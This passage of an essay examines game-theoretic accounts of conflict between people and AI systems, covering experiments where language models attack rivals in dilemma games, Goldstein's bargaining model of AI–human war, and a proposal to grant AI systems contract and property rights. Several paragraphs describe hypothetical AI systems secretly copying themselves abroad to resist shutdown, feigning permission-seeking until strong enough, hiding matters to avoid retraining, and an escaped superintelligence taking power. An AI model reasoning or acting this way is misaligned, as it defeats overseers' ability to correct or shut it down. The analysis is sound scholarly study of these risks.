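| Three players, length unknown | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two players, both told there are ten rounds | 100% | 1.7 |

Chupilkin calls this game a security dilemma, but a player did best by attacking a peaceful opponent. That makes it a prisoner's dilemma by the ranking used for the data-centre race, so the high rate of war does not show that the models were afraid. In the human button games, by contrast, nobody could profit from a strike.

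In the games with messages, a message reached the other player only after the round in which it was sent. Nearly all the wars in these games broke out in the first round, so nothing the players wrote could have prevented those first attacks. The prospect of talking, or just instructions that mentioned it, apparently made the models less likely to attack.

Cobben and colleagues tested five remedies on six models by adding a passage to each dilemma. The most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player, which raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 points. This may show only that models do what a trustworthy adviser recommends. Real rivals first have to find a mediator they both trust.

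Reassurance backfired in Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. When AI models learned from a message or a contract that the other side would give way, they often did not give way themselves. The share of games in which neither gave way rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. The deterrence model predicts this response from a rival that would rather win than settle.

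### People and an AI system as rivals

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks what would happen between humanity and AI systems that are about as powerful, have conflicting goals, and can anticipate others' decisions. He starts from the premise that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and autonomy.

Suppose an AI system runs a shipping company and cares only about punctual deliveries. It would have a use for more money, more computers and a backup copy of itself abroad. A system planning to seize power would want the same things, so people who discovered the backup would learn little about the system's motives. But they would know that it had become harder to switch off, and they might decide to shut it down while they still could. If the system foresaw this, its concern for deliveries would give it a reason to make more copies and hide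 them better.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, questions the mathematical results that others use to argue that AI agents would tend to seek power. Developers can try to train a system to ask before it acquires anything. If this training worked on harmless systems, discovering that a system had secretly copied itself would be strong evidence that it was dangerous. Finding no secret copy would be much weaker evidence that the system was safe, since a hostile system would also ask permission until it was strong enough to act without it.

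Goldstein relies on a bargaining model of war from the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some deal to fighting. Suppose the two sides dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. If they agree that the AI system has a 40% chance of winning, it expects 30 from a war and people expect 50. Both sides would then prefer any deal that gives the system between 30 and 50.

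Bargaining can fail when the sides disagree about who would win. If the system thinks its chance of winning is 70% while people still put that chance at 40%, the system wants at least 60 and people want at least 50, but there is only 100 to share. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody can fully interpret how the systems work, and people and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same facts.

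Bargaining can also fail when power is shifting, even if the sides agree about everything. Suppose both know that the system's chance of winning is 40% now and will be 80% next year. People expect 50 from fighting today, but next year the system could demand at least 70, leaving them no more than 30. To prevent a war, the system would have to promise not to use its future strength, and nothing would enforce that promise. The result could be a preventive war that neither side wanted.

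If fighting started, it might also be hard to contain. Human enemies sometimes limit a war by sparing each other's cities and civilians, but an AI system may have neither, so there would be no obvious limit for both sides to respect. Goldstein therefore suggests giving AI systems some territory of their own. He also proposes measuring AI capabilities more carefully, capping their growth, designing systems that analyse information as people do, and letting AI systems take part in democratic politics. He doesn't assume AI systems would need a government to fight, and thinks a conflict might look more like a civil war.

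### Rights that make promises credible

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that people and capable AI systems with conflicting goals would by default face a prisoner's dilemma. They propose that the law change this by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. A system that cannot own money or go to court has little to gain from working with people, because anyone who promises to pay it can refuse.

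The invented figures below illustrate what trade could change. Each column gives one side's payoffs, and an attack ends the trade.

| Outcome for one side | No trade | Trade worth 20 to each | Trade worth 60 to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 60 | 80 | 120 |
| It attacks a peaceful rival | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Both attack | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| It stays peaceful and the rival attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

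Without trade, each side prefers to attack even a rival that it fully trusts to stay peaceful. Trade worth 20 makes peace the best outcome for both sides, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Fear can still cause a war, because staying peaceful is the better choice only for a side that is at least 75% sure the other will too. With trade worth 60, a side needs to be only 38% sure.

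Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems only a right not to be harmed would do little. People would be most tempted to break that promise when they were most frightened, and they would get nothing in return for keeping it. Contracts, by contrast, can start small, and a court can enforce each one even if the parties distrust each other. Every completed contract also lets each side see the other keep its word, although an AI system with hostile plans would honour small contracts too.

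People would still control the courts and the laws, and could repeal the rights if they became afraid. An AI system would therefore have to trust people to keep a scheme that was meant to replace trust. The best reply is that many businesses would come to depend on trade with AI systems and would resist repeal. The same kind of dependence makes it costly for countries with close economic ties to fall out.

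### Where the comparison with states breaks down

People can inspect and retrain an AI system in ways that no state can inspect or retrain another. They can copy it, test it in thousands of simulated crises, read its written reasoning, and try to change its goals if they dislike what they find. A developer might also produce a system that does not mind being shut down. Such a system would have no security dilemma with its owner, because it would not fear threats to its existence.

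Those who take the danger seriously reply that inspection is less reliable than it sounds. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without a deadline would have judged it almost too gentle. Goldstein adds that current training methods give systems goals only indirectly, so a goal that looks right in training can turn out differently in the world. Retraining can also be a reason for conflict, because a system that cares about its present goals would regard a change to them much as a government regards conquest, and would have reason to hide anything that might prompt it.

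The two arguments are strongest at different times. People have the advantage as long as they control every computer a system runs on. According to The Debrief, Goldstein himself thinks the danger comes later, when AI systems control enough resources that their chance of winning outweighs the advantage people have from designing them to be shut down. The early period is therefore the best time to look for hostile goals, and a race between companies or countries would shorten it.

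Another objection is that rights might help a hostile AI system arm itself. If it could own property, it could buy computers, and it would trade peacefully only until it no longer needed to. In the example above, if its earnings raised the value of a successful attack from 70 to 130, even trade worth 60 would not make peace the better outcome. The proposal is therefore in tension with Goldstein's own advice to cap the growth of AI capabilities, since a growing system creates the shift in power he fears.

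Supporters can answer that refusing rights would not stop the growth, because companies will give their systems money and computers whenever it is profitable. The law could also limit what an AI system may own. Neither answer helps if a system becomes far stronger than humanity. Goldstein accepts this and says his kind of analysis no longer applies once the gap in power is like that between people and the ants they step on. Rendall and colleagues think an escaped superintelligence could itself become the authority above states, ending the condition that creates security dilemmas between them, though hardly anyone would choose that outcome.

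The comparison with states also assumes that an AI system has goals stable enough to bargain over. The experiments give some reason to doubt this, since models changed their answers when the same question included numbers, and often when it was repeated. It is also unclear who would be making the promise when several copies of a system are running at once and its developer may soon replace them all. Goldstein replies that his argument applies equally to a single agent, a swarm of copies or a union of different systems, because what matters is the game they are in. A swarm could fight without agreeing on much, but keeping a bargain would be harder.

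States have a milder version of this problem whenever their governments change. Corporations have partly solved it, because a company still owes its debts after its managers leave, and a court can seize its property to collect them. Similarly, an AI system could legally own an account that paid for broken contracts whichever version of the model was running. But the account would cover only ordinary debts, and people would fear that the next version might want something worth more than everything in it.
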